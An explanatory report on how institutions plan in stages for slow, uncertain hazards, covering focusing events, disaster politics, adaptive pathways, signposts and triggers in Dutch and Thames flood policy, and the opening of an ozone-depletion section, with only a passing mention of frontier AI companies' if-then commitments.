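# Governing slow, uncertain risks before the hazard is observed: how institutions plan in stages, and what this offers for frontier AI

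## What it means to govern a hazard nobody has observed

An unobserved hazard is a harmful event or process that has not yet happened in the form or on the scale that people fear. People estimate its likelihood from theory, models or precedents from the distant past, because there is no series of recent cases to count. Examples include the collapse of the Atlantic's overturning circulation and a quantum computer that breaks today's encryption. Sea-level rise and asteroid impact also qualify, since smaller versions of both have happened, but not at the size that worries planners. The hazard is the event or process itself, such as the rising sea, not the damage it does, such as a flooded town.

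Governing a hazard nobody has observed is mostly a matter of timing. Waiting for proof may leave no time to act, since a sea wall, a treaty or a new encryption standard takes years or decades to put in place. Acting early may mean spending money on a danger that never arrives, and an agency that has alarmed the public for nothing may find that fewer people listen to its next warning. Officials cannot rely on experts to tell them when to act, because experts can offer only projections of what would happen under stated assumptions, and for hazards of this kind qualified people often reject one another's assumptions.

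### Disaster first, rules afterwards

Governments usually avoid this problem by waiting for a disaster, then providing relief and making new rules later, if at all. In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon called such a disaster a "focusing event", a crisis that pushes a problem onto a crowded government agenda. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) recounts how Thomas Birkland, who also studies disaster politics, later tightened the definition. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, and it must cause harm or show that harm is possible. The harm must be concentrated in a particular place or community, and the public and policymakers must learn of the event at almost the same time. A short "window" then opens in which advocates can attach a solution they already had to the problem that now has everyone's attention.

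The *Exxon Valdez* is a standard example of a disaster that changed policy. The tanker ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and the spill ended a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year and changed the rules on preventing and responding to spills. Many other disasters have changed little. School shootings in the United States repeatedly draw political attention but seldom change the law, and DeLeo and colleagues point out that much post-disaster legislation only sends more money to existing programmes. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) called his earlier theory "rather mechanistic". He now argues that an event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but guarantees neither new policy nor learning.

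Making laws after a disaster still works tolerably well where disasters repeat and a society can survive each one. The first victims go unprotected, but their losses prompt laws that protect others, as when one tanker ran aground and the law that followed covered later tankers. This approach fails if the first event may also be the worst, or if nobody can undo the damage. A large asteroid strike would draw ample political attention, but too late to protect the people it hit.

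This route can also fail for slow hazards, because they may never produce a sudden event. DeLeo and colleagues argue that even Covid-19 lacked the main features of a focusing event, because experts had expected a pandemic, it had no single location, and it unfolded over months. Problems like this reach the agenda through indicators, such as case counts, that accumulate over time. Kingdon thought it usually took an event to make anyone act on these indicators. Sometimes they accumulate so fast that they have the same effect as an event, as in the 2009 swine flu pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic, but by then little time is left to prepare.

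### What voters reward

Politicians could prepare before a disaster happens, but the best-known study of whether they gain anything by doing so is discouraging. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined election returns, federal spending records and damage estimates for 3,141 U.S. counties (excluding Alaska, which does not report votes by county) over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, they added up federal spending on disaster relief and on disaster preparedness in the three years before each election, then tested whether the president's party did better where that spending had risen. Their regressions included fixed effects for each county, which remove permanent local differences such as an exposed coastline, and for each election year, which remove changes that affected the whole country at once.

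Raising disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 a person gained the incumbent party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote in a county, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was close to zero and statistically indistinguishable from it. Relief gained votes only when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost a crop. Relief money for collective purposes, such as clearing debris, gained the incumbents nothing. The federal budget also favored relief, averaging $3.05 billion a year for relief and $195 million for preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

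Healy and Malhotra also estimated what the neglect cost by regressing each county's disaster damage on preparedness spending in the previous two election cycles. Spending 1 per cent more was associated with 0.105 per cent less damage. Damage averaged $47.0 billion a cycle, so that reduction was worth about $49.4 million, while the extra spending cost about $6.7 million. By this estimate, each dollar of preparedness saved $7.37 within a single four-year cycle. The total rises to about $15 when later cycles are counted, assuming interest at 4 per cent a year and works that lose 6 per cent of their value a year.

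The much-quoted $15 figure is an average over the projects that the government chose to fund. If officials fund the most urgent projects first, as Healy and Malhotra concede they probably do, the next project will return less. The estimate is also imprecise. The standard error on the 0.105 implies a 95 per cent range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the single-cycle figure, though even the bottom of that range is more than the dollar spent. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) cites a separate figure from the US Chamber of Commerce, $13 saved for each dollar invested in preparation.

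It is less clear whether voters are indifferent to prevention, because Healy and Malhotra observed votes, not opinions. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 per cent put prevention ahead of relief and 20 per cent did the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors running for re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Referendum results also suggest that voters support prevention, though there are few of them. Voters approved 82 per cent of 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness, compared with 75 per cent of legislative referendums in general.

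Both sets of findings can be true if voters would reward prevention but rarely hear about it. Relief payments follow heavy television coverage of a disaster, while almost nobody hears that a levee has been strengthened. Gilens and colleagues lean towards this explanation, and their experiment removed the difference in visibility by describing both kinds of spending to every respondent in matching terms. Healy and Malhotra looked for a visibility effect and found no reward even for the biggest preparedness projects, but they had no measure of media coverage, so the question remains open. The surveys are only mildly reassuring for an unobserved hazard. They covered natural and public health disasters, which Americans have lived through, and some of the referendums followed a disaster. Support for spending on something without precedent could well be weaker.

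Even when a disaster draws attention to a hazard, that attention may not last, as Hurricane Katrina shows. In January 2005 experts were describing the flood defences of California's Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action came only after Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. The next year, 64 per cent of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. In New Orleans, 30 per cent of residents polled in late 2006 named levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2 per cent of voters there named flood protection as their top concern. The two polls asked slightly different questions, so the true fall was probably less steep, but it was surely large. The city had been through this before. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government set out to improve the city's levees by 1978. The completion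 date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still unfinished when Katrina struck.

### Planning without an agreed forecast

When planners cannot wait for a disaster before they act, the obvious alternative is to rely on a forecast. Lempert and Miro describe this traditional method in the teaching video *Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty (DMDU)* as "predict-then-act", in which the planner predicts future conditions and makes the decision that suits them best. It works well when uncertainties are small, but badly when the forecast leaves out something that matters. Most forecasts for the rail tunnel under the English Channel ignored low-cost airlines and the price cuts that ferry operators would make. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still had not reached the passenger numbers its planners had counted on.

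With an unobserved hazard, there may not even be an agreed forecast. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from RAND, the American research organisation that developed several of the methods in this field, gives the standard definition. Uncertainty is deep when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that describes the system, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes. When they disagree, a plan built on one side's forecast gives anyone who rejects that forecast a reason to reject the plan.

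The alternative is called "monitor and adapt". Planners first work out the conditions under which present measures would fail, without predicting when that will happen. They then act in stages, taking cheap or reversible steps now, keeping expensive options available, and deciding in advance which observation will trigger the next step. Flood planners in the Netherlands and on the Thames developed the best-known versions. Frontier AI companies have adopted something similar in their if-then commitments, which are promises to take a specified measure if a model shows a specified capability. The method is laborious, and an ordinary forecast works as well with less effort when the future is fairly predictable or the options are few.

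A signpost is a quantity that someone monitors to see which possible future is developing, such as the sea level at a harbour. The threshold is the point at which present measures are no longer enough. A trigger is a value of the signpost, chosen in advance, at which a decision or action must start. The trigger must come before the threshold because every measure has a lead time, the interval between deciding on it and having it work.

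### The arithmetic of a trigger

Take an invented dike that can cope with 60 cm of sea-level rise above today's level, and suppose that replacing it takes 25 years from decision to completion. The threshold is 60 cm. The trigger has to sit below it by however much the sea will rise while the builders are at work:

trigger = threshold − (rate of rise × lead time)

| Rate of rise | Rise during the 25 years of work | Decision due at | When that is |
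|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm a year | 10 cm | 50 cm | in 125 years |
| 10 mm a year | 25 cm | 35 cm | in 35 years |
| 30 mm a year | 75 cm | already overdue | 5 years ago |

If the sea rises 4 mm a year, the present generation can leave the dike alone and monitor the tide gauge. At 30 mm a year, the rise reaches 60 cm in 20 years, five years before a replacement ordered today would be ready. The dividing line is 24 mm a year, at which the sea would use up the 60 cm margin in exactly 25 years. Above that rate, even careful monitoring cannot provide a trigger for ordering the replacement in time, because an order placed today would already be too late.

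A trigger works, then, only if the hazard moves slowly relative to the lead time. It can also become outdated if the hazard speeds up. Suppose the authorities set a trigger at 50 cm on the assumption that the sea rises 4 mm a year, and the rate then climbs to 10 mm. When the gauge reads 50 cm, they have ten years left to do a job that takes 25, so the land behind the dike lacks adequate protection for 15 years even though everyone followed the plan. One remedy is to monitor the rate as well as the level. *Assessing the Capacity of Adaptive Policy Pathways to Adapt on Time* (Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans, 2019) gives the example of a signpost that tracks the average rate of sea-level rise at one location over ten years, with a trigger of 10 mm a year. However, a ten-year average is slow to reflect a sudden acceleration.

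The other remedy is to shorten the lead time. If the authorities buy the land, finish the design and obtain the permits beforehand, the remaining work might take 15 years instead of 25. Even at 30 mm a year, the trigger would then stand at 15 cm, which is still five years away. This preparation costs far less than a dike, and it can make a trigger workable for a hazard that would otherwise move too fast. Where that is impossible, or where the hazard comes in a single jump with no gradual change to measure, the authorities must either build now or accept the risk.

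### False alarms and late action

Unlike the gauge described so far, real signposts are noisy, especially for rare extremes. Severe floods are so infrequent that, with only a few decades of records, it is hard to tell a change in risk from a run of bad luck. Any trigger will therefore sometimes mislead. It may produce a false alarm, where the trigger fires but the hazard does not follow, or late action, where the hazard arrives and the trigger has not fired in time.

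Raso and colleagues treat "regretful action" (a false alarm) and "missed adaptation" (a miss) as the two errors of a statistical test. A false alarm occurs when the signpost reading reaches the trigger while conditions are still what they are today. A miss occurs when the reading stays below the trigger even though conditions have reached the threshold. Raising the trigger makes false alarms rarer but misses more common, so reducing both requires a better signpost.

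In an example from Raso and colleagues, a measure costs $1 million, and not having it when it is needed causes a loss of $2 million. The expected regret is $1 million if the trigger is set so low that it always fires, and $2 million if it is set so high that it never does. Suppose a value in between gives a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 20 per cent chance of a miss (these two percentages are invented). The weighted costs are then $0.1 million and $0.4 million. Their total of $0.5 million is lower than the regret at either extreme, so monitoring is worthwhile. If the signpost is so poor that no trigger value keeps both costs low, Raso and colleagues advise that it may be better to take a robust measure at the outset than to adapt later.

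This calculation is harder when nobody has observed the hazard. Planners can estimate the false-alarm rate from records of present conditions, but they have to use a model to estimate the miss rate, because nobody has recorded the conditions it concerns. Experts may disagree about that very model. Adding the costs of the two errors also leaves out how likely the hazard is to arrive, which experts usually dispute as well.

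Raso and colleagues think selecting a signpost is largely a technical matter of extracting the most information from the data. Choosing the trigger value, T, is not purely technical, because it shifts costs from some people to others. Taxpayers on high ground pay for a dike that turns out to be unnecessary, while the households behind it bear the damage if it is built too late. The two groups will want different triggers, and data cannot settle that disagreement.

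### Four questions

Institutions have had to plan in this way for sea-level rise, ozone depletion, asteroid impact, earthquakes in Japan, the collapse of Atlantic circulation and quantum code-breaking. They are now trying to do the same for frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models. These hazards have little in common physically, but four questions make it possible to compare how institutions plan for them.

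1. What started it? If a disaster did, even a smaller or distant one, the case says little about acting without one.
2. What was the trigger? Some plans have a number that somebody fixed in advance, and some have only an intention to reconsider. Where there is a number, it matters whether it left enough lead time.
3. Who coordinated? Somebody has to gather the evidence, declare that the trigger has been met, and bring into line the people who must then act, and it may or may not be a standing organisation with the authority to do so.
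4. What happened when the projections changed? A staged plan ought to survive a new estimate with its dates moved and its logic intact. A plan that depended on one forecast has to be defended or torn up.

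## Sea-level rise: Dutch and Thames flood planning since the 1953 disaster

The Netherlands plans for high water because much of the country is low-lying. *Adaptive flood risk management planning based on a comprehensive flood risk conceptualisation* (Klijn, Kreibich and colleagues, 2015) reports that more than 55 per cent of the country's surface is prone to flooding, 40 per cent lies below mean sea level, and about 3,000 km of primary flood defences protect most of the land at risk. The Dutch have experience of floods. The hazard they have not yet observed is a sea one, three or five metres higher than today's, and nobody knows when it will come. Dutch flood policy began in response to a disaster and was only later based on projections.

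### From a disaster to a projection

In 1953 a North Sea storm surge broke through the dikes of the south-west Netherlands. It drowned 1,836 people, destroyed 47,000 homes and 500 km of dikes, and caused damage equal to 10 per cent of GDP (Bloemen, Van Der Steen and Van Der Wal, *Designing a century ahead*, 2018). A committee of experts, the first Delta Committee, then designed the Delta Works, a system of dams, dikes and storm surge barriers that took decades to complete. A storm surge barrier is a set of movable gates that stay open in ordinary weather to let ships and tides pass, and close ahead of a storm.

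The Dutch could act very quickly after the 1953 disaster because they already had plans, according to Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging's *Zeespiegelstijging en Nederland* (2026), the final report of a six-year government research programme on sea-level rise. Response plans were also ready when the Rhine and the Meuse rose dangerously high in 1993 and again in 1995. In 1995 the authorities evacuated a large part of the river district. A research programme might be expected to favour advance planning, but the claim fits Kingdon's account, in which a disaster mainly helps people who already have a solution.

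By the early 2000s the everyday risk of flooding was largely under control, but dike maintenance had fallen behind, the land was sinking and the climate was changing. The safety standards reflected the population and investments of the early 1960s and took no account of climate change. According to Bloemen and colleagues, water managers agreed that "something should be done" but did not agree on what.

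Hurricane Katrina sped up this debate in 2005. The Finance Ministry was also asking questions about the water budget, and the Senate passed a resolution urging the government to draw up a long-term plan. In 2007 the cabinet approved a national adaptation strategy that ranked flood safety among the most pressing issues. Agreement on the problem brought money for research but not for construction. Early that year, supporters had tried to claim €500 million for adaptation measures as part of a €20 billion investment agenda, but the proposal never reached the talks on forming a new government. A lobby for research won €50 million on condition that the users of the research matched it.

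The government then sought advice from the independent second Delta Committee, which reported in 2008. The committee assumed that the climate would definitely change, the sea would surely rise and river flows would probably shift. It recommended a long-term Delta Programme, a Delta Fund to pay for it and a Delta Commissioner to lead it, and the government adopted all three. According to Klijn and colleagues, the reasoning was that anticipating a flood costs less than recovering from one.

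The 2008 advice is one of the better examples of a government acting on a projection, because no Dutch flood prompted it. It is not a pure example, since Hurricane Katrina had recently shown what happens when the defences of a rich, low-lying city fail, and the Dutch also remembered 1953. A country without either reminder might have found the same projection much easier to ignore.

### What each institution protects against

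The Delta Programme formally started in 2010, and the Delta Act gave the programme, the fund and the commissioner a basis in law. This helps protect them from changes of government, because a cabinet that lost interest would have to ask parliament to amend the act, which is harder than quietly letting a policy lapse.

The commissioner coordinates the ministries, provinces, municipalities and regional water authorities that share responsibility for Dutch water, each of which also has other duties. The commissioner, currently Co Verdaas, reports on their work once a year and makes concrete proposals for the years ahead. According to the Delta Programme, the report comes out on *Prinsjesdag*, the state opening of parliament in September. The government presents its budget the same day, so flood protection comes up when ministers divide the money, even in years without a flood. The commissioner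 can only advise the cabinet, which makes the decisions.

The fund is meant to protect long projects, such as a dike programme that runs to 2050, from ministers who might otherwise spend the money on something more urgent each autumn. But it is too small to cover the expected costs. In *Choosing, sharing and adapting*, the Delta Programme expected a budget of about €29 billion for its measures between 2015 and 2050, against costs of about €38 billion, give or take €4 billion, mainly because more dikes needed strengthening than planners had thought. The province of South Holland has since put the shortfall at €12 billion, with €28 billion available and €40 billion needed, according to Omroep Archipel's *Provincie vraagt Rijk om oplossing voor tekort van 12 miljard euro*.

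Every six years the partners also review the programme's main decisions and regional strategies, to avoid being stuck with an outdated plan. Bloemen and colleagues would call this review a "periodic" trigger, because the calendar sets it off. A "stochastic" trigger fires only when monitoring detects a change. A periodic trigger helps where the data are noisy and the science is disputed, because the review can begin without proof that anything has changed. It also makes changing course less embarrassing, since revision is already part of the plan. Bloemen and colleagues argue that adaptive policy needs a political culture in which revising the plan counts as success, and that such a culture does not arise by itself.

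### Adaptive pathways

The programme's planning method, adaptive pathways, is the Dutch version of "monitor and adapt". Once planners know the threshold of the present measure, they list the measures that could replace or extend it and estimate how long each would last. They then subtract each measure's lead time to find the latest date for choosing it.

The 1953 surge also flooded the east coast of England, and Britain later built the Thames Barrier, which has protected London since 1982. The Thames Estuary 2100 study had to look beyond the barrier, and its planners proposed arranging future measures in "decision pipelines". Klijn and colleagues describe the Dutch pathways as a further development of that idea.

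The result is a map of possible routes. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes measures that could be drawn as such a map for fresh water in the low-lying midwest, where salt water moves further up the rivers in dry summers. The present measure, a supply channel near Gouda with a planned capacity of 15 cubic metres a second, would be a line running from left to right as conditions get worse, ending where that capacity is no longer enough. Before that point, the line would fork into four options: enlarging the channel to 24 cubic metres a second, adding an inlet further upstream, keeping salt from moving up the rivers, or accepting saltier water and growing different crops or using the land for other purposes.

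A mark on the map shows the last moment for choosing each branch. The mark comes long before the threshold for a measure that takes decades to build, and much later for one that can add to something already in place. In an illustrative map by Haasnoot and colleagues, four measures make nine possible routes, and a scorecard lists the costs and benefits of each route. The map has two time scales, one for slow climate change and one for fast. If scientists revise their projections, the dates change but the thresholds and branches stay the same.

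Planners do not have to choose an option now, but they do have to avoid ruling one out by accident. Many of the cheapest steps in the Dutch plan therefore reserve land or sand for later use. The government is updating the strips of land that it keeps free beside dikes for future strengthening, and it is trying to protect the supply of North Sea sand, which it pumps onto the coast to replace eroded sand. Neither step protects anyone from a flood today, but without them houses and wind farms could take the space that a later generation will need.

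The method does not suit every hazard. Bloemen and colleagues distinguish processes with a trend that people can follow, such as sea-level rise, from hazards that appear only as sudden events, such as large earthquakes and tsunamis. For sudden hazards, they recommend starting with measures that would work in most futures, though they call the classification tentative.

### Planning by water level instead of by date

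Pathways make planning decisions depend less on the unresolved argument over projections. Klijn and colleagues report that the Royal Netherlands Meteorological Institute (KNMI), which publishes the country's climate scenarios, refused to attach probabilities to its four scenarios because the uncertainty was too great. Planners therefore had no official probabilities to use in choosing a dike height. The Delta Programme combined the climate scenarios with equally uncertain projections of population and economic growth to explore when a problem might arise and how large it might be.

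The research programme on sea-level rise went further when it began in 2019. Its researchers tested the country's defences against fixed rises of between 0.5 m and 5 m, whatever the year in which the sea might reach them. The infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, explained the choice to parliament in June 2026, in the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Afronding Kennisprogramma zeespiegelstijging* (2026). Scientists update their climate scenarios regularly, and the programme did not want its findings to expire each time. The main results in the minister's letter read like a list of thresholds:

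| Rise in sea level | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 0.4 m | At IJmuiden, west of Amsterdam, water managers can no longer drain water to the sea by gravity and depend on pumps |
| 0.6 m | The present storm surge barriers have to close more often |
| 0.8–1.0 m | The Afsluitdijk, the dam that separates Lake IJssel from the Wadden Sea, also depends on pumps for drainage |
| 1 m | 60 per cent of the primary defences, over 2,100 km, must be higher and wider than in 2050 |
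| 3 m | The present approach to flood protection is still technically workable up to at least this point |
| 5 m | Adding sand still keeps the coastline in place, but takes far more sand than today |

In 2026 the Dutch press and parliament discussed the news that climate scientists were dropping the highest emissions scenario. In a memo of 4 June, officials at the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat (2026) advised the minister that this had no direct effect on the programme's findings. A one-metre rise would still overload the same dikes, though it might come later. The minister told parliament much the same, and added that a slower rise might make it easier for measures to keep up. A plan built around a single date for a one-metre rise would have needed reworking.

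This was the easier kind of revision because it gave the planners more time, whereas a projection of faster rise would have left them less. The main findings of the programme's final report are that the country can remain protected up to 3 m of rise in any case, and in principle up to 5 m, but only if the sea does not rise too fast. The scenarios affect whether the Dutch can build quickly enough, not the water levels themselves.

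The government also states the 3 m figure more firmly now than it did at first. A ministerial letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, in its 2023–24 session described a calculation that the main defences could technically "probably" absorb a rise of 3 m, assuming that the authorities kept strengthening the dikes after 2050 and other circumstances stayed the same. By June 2026 the minister was writing "at least" 3 m. Officials still attached hard conditions: enough sand, clay, space, money and people to do the work.

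Staged planning is usually a way to make governments act sooner, but this research also helped the ministry justify holding off on an expensive project that would be hard to reverse. According to the June memo, various groups were pressing the government to make fundamental choices at once, such as damming the Nieuwe Waterweg, the shipping channel that connects Rotterdam to the sea. That pressure was an important reason for starting the programme. The findings gave the ministry an argument for leaving the channel open for now, since the existing approach could cope with more than the advocates of a dam supposed.

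### The Signal Group's warning

Since 2017, the Signal Group has monitored the signposts between reviews. It consists of about ten experts from KNMI, the national statistics office, the water research institute Deltares and similar bodies. The Delta Programme's *Adaptive delta management* explains that they use a method with eight indicators and report to the commissioner every year. Because the members come from the country's main knowledge institutes, a minister or water authority that dislikes a warning cannot easily dismiss it as one scientist's opinion.

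Haasnoot and colleagues helped to design the system, and one of them, van Alphen, worked on the commissioner's staff. They wanted signposts that were measurable, changed early enough, rarely misled, and were convincing to officials and relevant to their decisions. These aims conflict. Flood damage convinces politicians, but it comes late and also depends on how much people have built behind the dikes. Global mean sea level gives a clearer and earlier signal than a gauge on the Dutch coast, where weather adds more noise, but no Dutch official is responsible for it. The designers therefore mixed signposts from different points in the chain from cause to effect, including the volume of sand the coast needs each year, the number of times the storm surge barriers close, and the number of winter days when Lake IJssel cannot drain. They also suggested counting the alarms that precede barrier closures,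 because alarms are more frequent than closures and so show a trend sooner.

Some of the programme's partners saw little need for a separate monitoring system, because the programme already used scenarios and reviewed its plans every six years. Others would not accept the system without an overview that gave a reason for each signpost. For this, the designers again looked to London, using the Thames Estuary study's ten indicators as a model for setting out their own list.

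One of the main signposts for sea-level rise is the projected rise along the Dutch coast in 2050, 2100 and 2200, which is not a measurement. It is worth monitoring because the strategies depend on assumptions about those years, and a new understanding of the Antarctic ice sheet would change the projections long before it changed any gauge reading. But monitoring projections also lets disagreements among modellers affect the planning again, after the pathways had done much to limit their influence.

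The programme also set no critical values for its signposts. The Signal Group counts a detectable trend or change in frequency as a signal, without requiring a set number of millimetres. This is looser than a trigger that obliges somebody to act. It avoids a dispute over the number and lets officials decide how much a signal matters after it arrives.

In 2017 the group gave an early signal that sea-level rise might be accelerating and might exceed the programme's scenarios. The government commissioned studies in response but did not raise any dikes ahead of schedule, and in 2019 the minister and the commissioner started the six-year research programme. That was a reasonable first stage, since the evidence was weak and research costs much less than construction. It does not show what the government would do if responding to a signal required billions of euros, which has not happened yet.

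### Can monitoring warn in time?

Most planners, including those in London, have chosen signposts by expert judgement without testing whether they would give enough warning. To test signposts statistically, Haasnoot and colleagues used many artificial records of weather and water, some for the present climate and some for a climate that warms by 4 °C by 2100. They calculated when a standard test would distinguish the warming records from the stable ones at the 5 per cent significance level.

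Sea level was the best signpost, showing a signal by 2035 on average. In half of the warming records, the summer shortage of rain relative to evaporation showed a trend between about 2025 and 2035. The average summer flow of the rivers took until 2035 to 2045. Engineers design the dikes for extreme river floods, but these are too rare to serve as a signpost, so average flow has to stand in for them. The warming scenario was severe, and all of these signals would presumably come later under milder warming.

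Haasnoot and colleagues suggest requiring stronger evidence for more costly responses. A result significant at 5 per cent would count as a strong signal, one between 5 and 15 per cent as moderate, and one up to 25 per cent as weak. A weak signal may justify research or preparation, while a new flood defence would normally need a strong one. For works that take 20 to 30 years, however, officials could still decide to build on a weak signal if the projections agree with it and a late response would be very harmful. The researchers also acknowledge that waiting for any signal at all is sometimes too risky.

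Raso and colleagues tested their method on the Afsluitdijk, a 32 km dam that must meet a safety standard of 1 in 10,000 years. They imagined a decision around 2050 with three possible outcomes. If the risk of failure had risen to 1 in 5,000 a year, the authorities would raise the dam. If it had fallen to 1 in 12,000, they could remove part of the outer structure and create a more natural shore. Otherwise, they would leave the dam as it was.

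The rate of sea-level rise was a good signpost as long as nothing else changed, but it gave almost no indication of stronger storms, which could equally endanger the dam. The highest water level of each year, averaged over 20 years, reflected both dangers, and a suitable trigger lay between 2.3 m and 2.6 m. However, this average could not reliably show that the risk had fallen. Adding data from four neighbouring gauges helped, but a real chance of error remained. The authorities could therefore use monitoring to judge when to strengthen the dam more reliably than when they might safely scale it back. As a result, a plan that allows adjustment in both directions may in practice only increase protection.

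Since that test, the Dutch have finished reinforcing the real dam, and in October 2026 the minister opened new sluices and pumps that raise its drainage capacity by 45 per cent. PortNews' *Netherlands completes 32-km Afsluitdijk upgrade, boosts discharge capacity 45%* (2026) gives about 2045 as the date when rising seas will require still more capacity. The Dutch can therefore already foresee the next decision on drainage, less than twenty years after the last one.

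Researchers in New Zealand addressed this by counting smaller floods, which happen often enough to show a change. For six harbours, they set the threshold at five floods in ten years as high as the sea now reaches about once a century. The trigger was five floods in ten years at a lower height, one with a 5 per cent chance of being reached in any year, and the early warning was five at a height with an 18 per cent chance. Across the six sites and three sea-level scenarios, the median start of the ten-year period was 2030 for the warning, 2043 for the trigger and 2054 for the threshold.

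The trigger thus comes about eleven years before the threshold. That might be enough time to plan a modest sea wall, but large defences can take 20 to 30 years. The dates also mark the start of a ten-year count of floods, so officials would recognise the trigger only after several of the floods had happened. The early warning comes about 24 years before the threshold. The researchers were 80 per cent confident that the early warning would precede the threshold, but only 50 per cent confident that the trigger would. They found it hard to define any trigger that would reliably come before the threshold without coming decades too soon.

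The same trigger definitions also do not work on every coast. At Zanzibar and at Cabo San Lucas in Mexico, where tides rather than storms cause most high water, a small rise in sea level makes floods much more common. The warning floods were already occurring at both places, and the three stages came too close together to be useful. At Cuxhaven in Germany and Galveston in Texas, where storm surges matter more, the signals came later and overlapped more. On some coasts, it may already be too late to use a trigger.

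### The 2026 review and the barriers

The second six-year review ended in September 2026 with the conclusion that continuing on the present course "is not an option", according to Deltaprogramma (2026), the programme's Dutch-language account of the outcome. In a June letter, the minister had described the present approach to flood protection as workable up to at least 3 m of sea-level rise. The conclusions differ because the letter was mainly about whether dikes and barriers could hold back the sea, while the review also covered fresh water, rivers and land use, where the problems are more immediate.

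Recent events also influenced the tone. The Rhine had fallen that summer to its lowest level in 80 years, and the government had formally declared a water shortage. Although the programme was designed to act ahead of disasters, Verdaas pointed to a recent one when presenting the review, saying that the summer's extremes had rubbed the country's noses in the facts, as Gore-Langton reports in *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026).

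The minister and the commissioner differ on what makes replacing the storm surge barriers necessary. The Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam reaches the end of its design life from 2070, and the Eastern Scheldt barrier from 2080. The minister wrote that age, not sea-level rise, would determine when the country first replaces them. He added that sea-level rise would not require a decision this century on whether to keep using barriers that open and close. Three months later the commissioner argued, in Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026), that preparations for new Delta Works to replace the Maeslant barrier must start now, because the climate is changing faster than expected.

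Both can be right, because preparing for a replacement is different from deciding on one. If a replacement takes 30 years, a barrier due in 2070 needs a decision by about 2040, which leaves some 14 years to study the options. The ministry expects the sea to have risen about 70 cm by the time the barriers are replaced, but the existing ones will start closing more often once it has risen 60 cm. Officials may therefore have to decide well before 2070 whether to let the barriers close more often, which would disrupt shipping, or to close them only at higher water levels, which would require higher dikes behind them.

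Because the barriers are ageing, Dutch planners have a date for a major decision that barely depends on sea-level projections. Few unobserved hazards offer such a date. Planners can agree that steel and concrete wear out even if they disagree about the future of the Antarctic ice sheet. The research programme expects the next comparable moment in 100 to 150 years, when the country starts preparing to replace the barriers a second time. By then the choice may be among open, closable and permanently dammed river mouths.

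The review added a development agenda and a research agenda for choices that cannot be made yet, so that work on them starts before they become urgent. Verdaas also wants the country to raise its spending on flood defence, fresh water and climate-proofing from about 1 per cent of GDP, or just over €11 billion a year, to at least 2 per cent. Nobody yet knows whether the cabinet and parliament will agree, and the shortfall in the Delta Fund is a discouraging sign.

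Maintenance may be a more immediate weakness than any projection. In 2025 two of the six storm surge barriers failed to meet their legal requirements, a senior government adviser on flood safety told EenVandaag in *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen*. The Maeslant barrier is allowed to fail at most once in every hundred closures, and the software that operates it needs replacing. The adviser said that technical improvements and closer supervision had followed. The finding of 3 m assumes that the defences work as designed, which even an excellent long-term plan cannot ensure if current repairs fall behind.

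### What changed in the municipalities

Much of the work falls to local governments, which decide where to put houses, drains and parks. In *Institutions for long-term problems*, Pot, de Vaan and Dewulf (2024) examined whether the Delta Programme had made seven Dutch municipalities more forward-looking. They studied the municipalities' adaptation strategies, investment plans and projects, and interviewed policymakers.

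The strategies were mostly forward-looking, but the projects tended to solve the municipalities' existing problems. Pot and colleagues nevertheless credit the programme with helping local governments take a longer view by giving them knowledge of their vulnerability to climate change, a broader understanding of the issue and guidance on writing their own policies. All three are forms of information, which may be why the programme's influence was easier to see in documents than in construction. A lack of money may also have discouraged forward-looking projects, as may the greater appeal of fixing a street that floods now.

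A project that solves a present problem can still be useful later, and the Delta Programme encourages measures that bring other benefits. Evidence of the programme's influence is also limited, because it covers the whole country and left no comparable Dutch municipalities outside it. The claim that it changed local thinking relies heavily on what officials wrote and said.

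## Ozone depletion: treaties signed before the cause was settled

Dutch planners could point to a flood that people remembered, but governments first restricted the chemicals suspected of thinning the ozone layer before anyone had measured any thinning. Ozone is a scarce gas in the stratosphere, the part of the atmosphere that begins some 10 to 15 km up, and it absorbs nearly all of the sun's most harmful ultraviolet radiation. The suspected chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), synthetic compounds then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam.

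### A loss too small to measure

Manufacturers liked CFCs because they do not burn, poison people or react with much else. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina pointed out the drawback. Since almost nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs, they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. The chlorine (Cl) then reacts with ozone (O₃):

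Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule, and the second frees the chlorine to react with another. According to Resources' *Aerosol Sprays Timing the Phaseout*, written soon after the first major review of the hypothesis, this chain reaction destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules before it ends.

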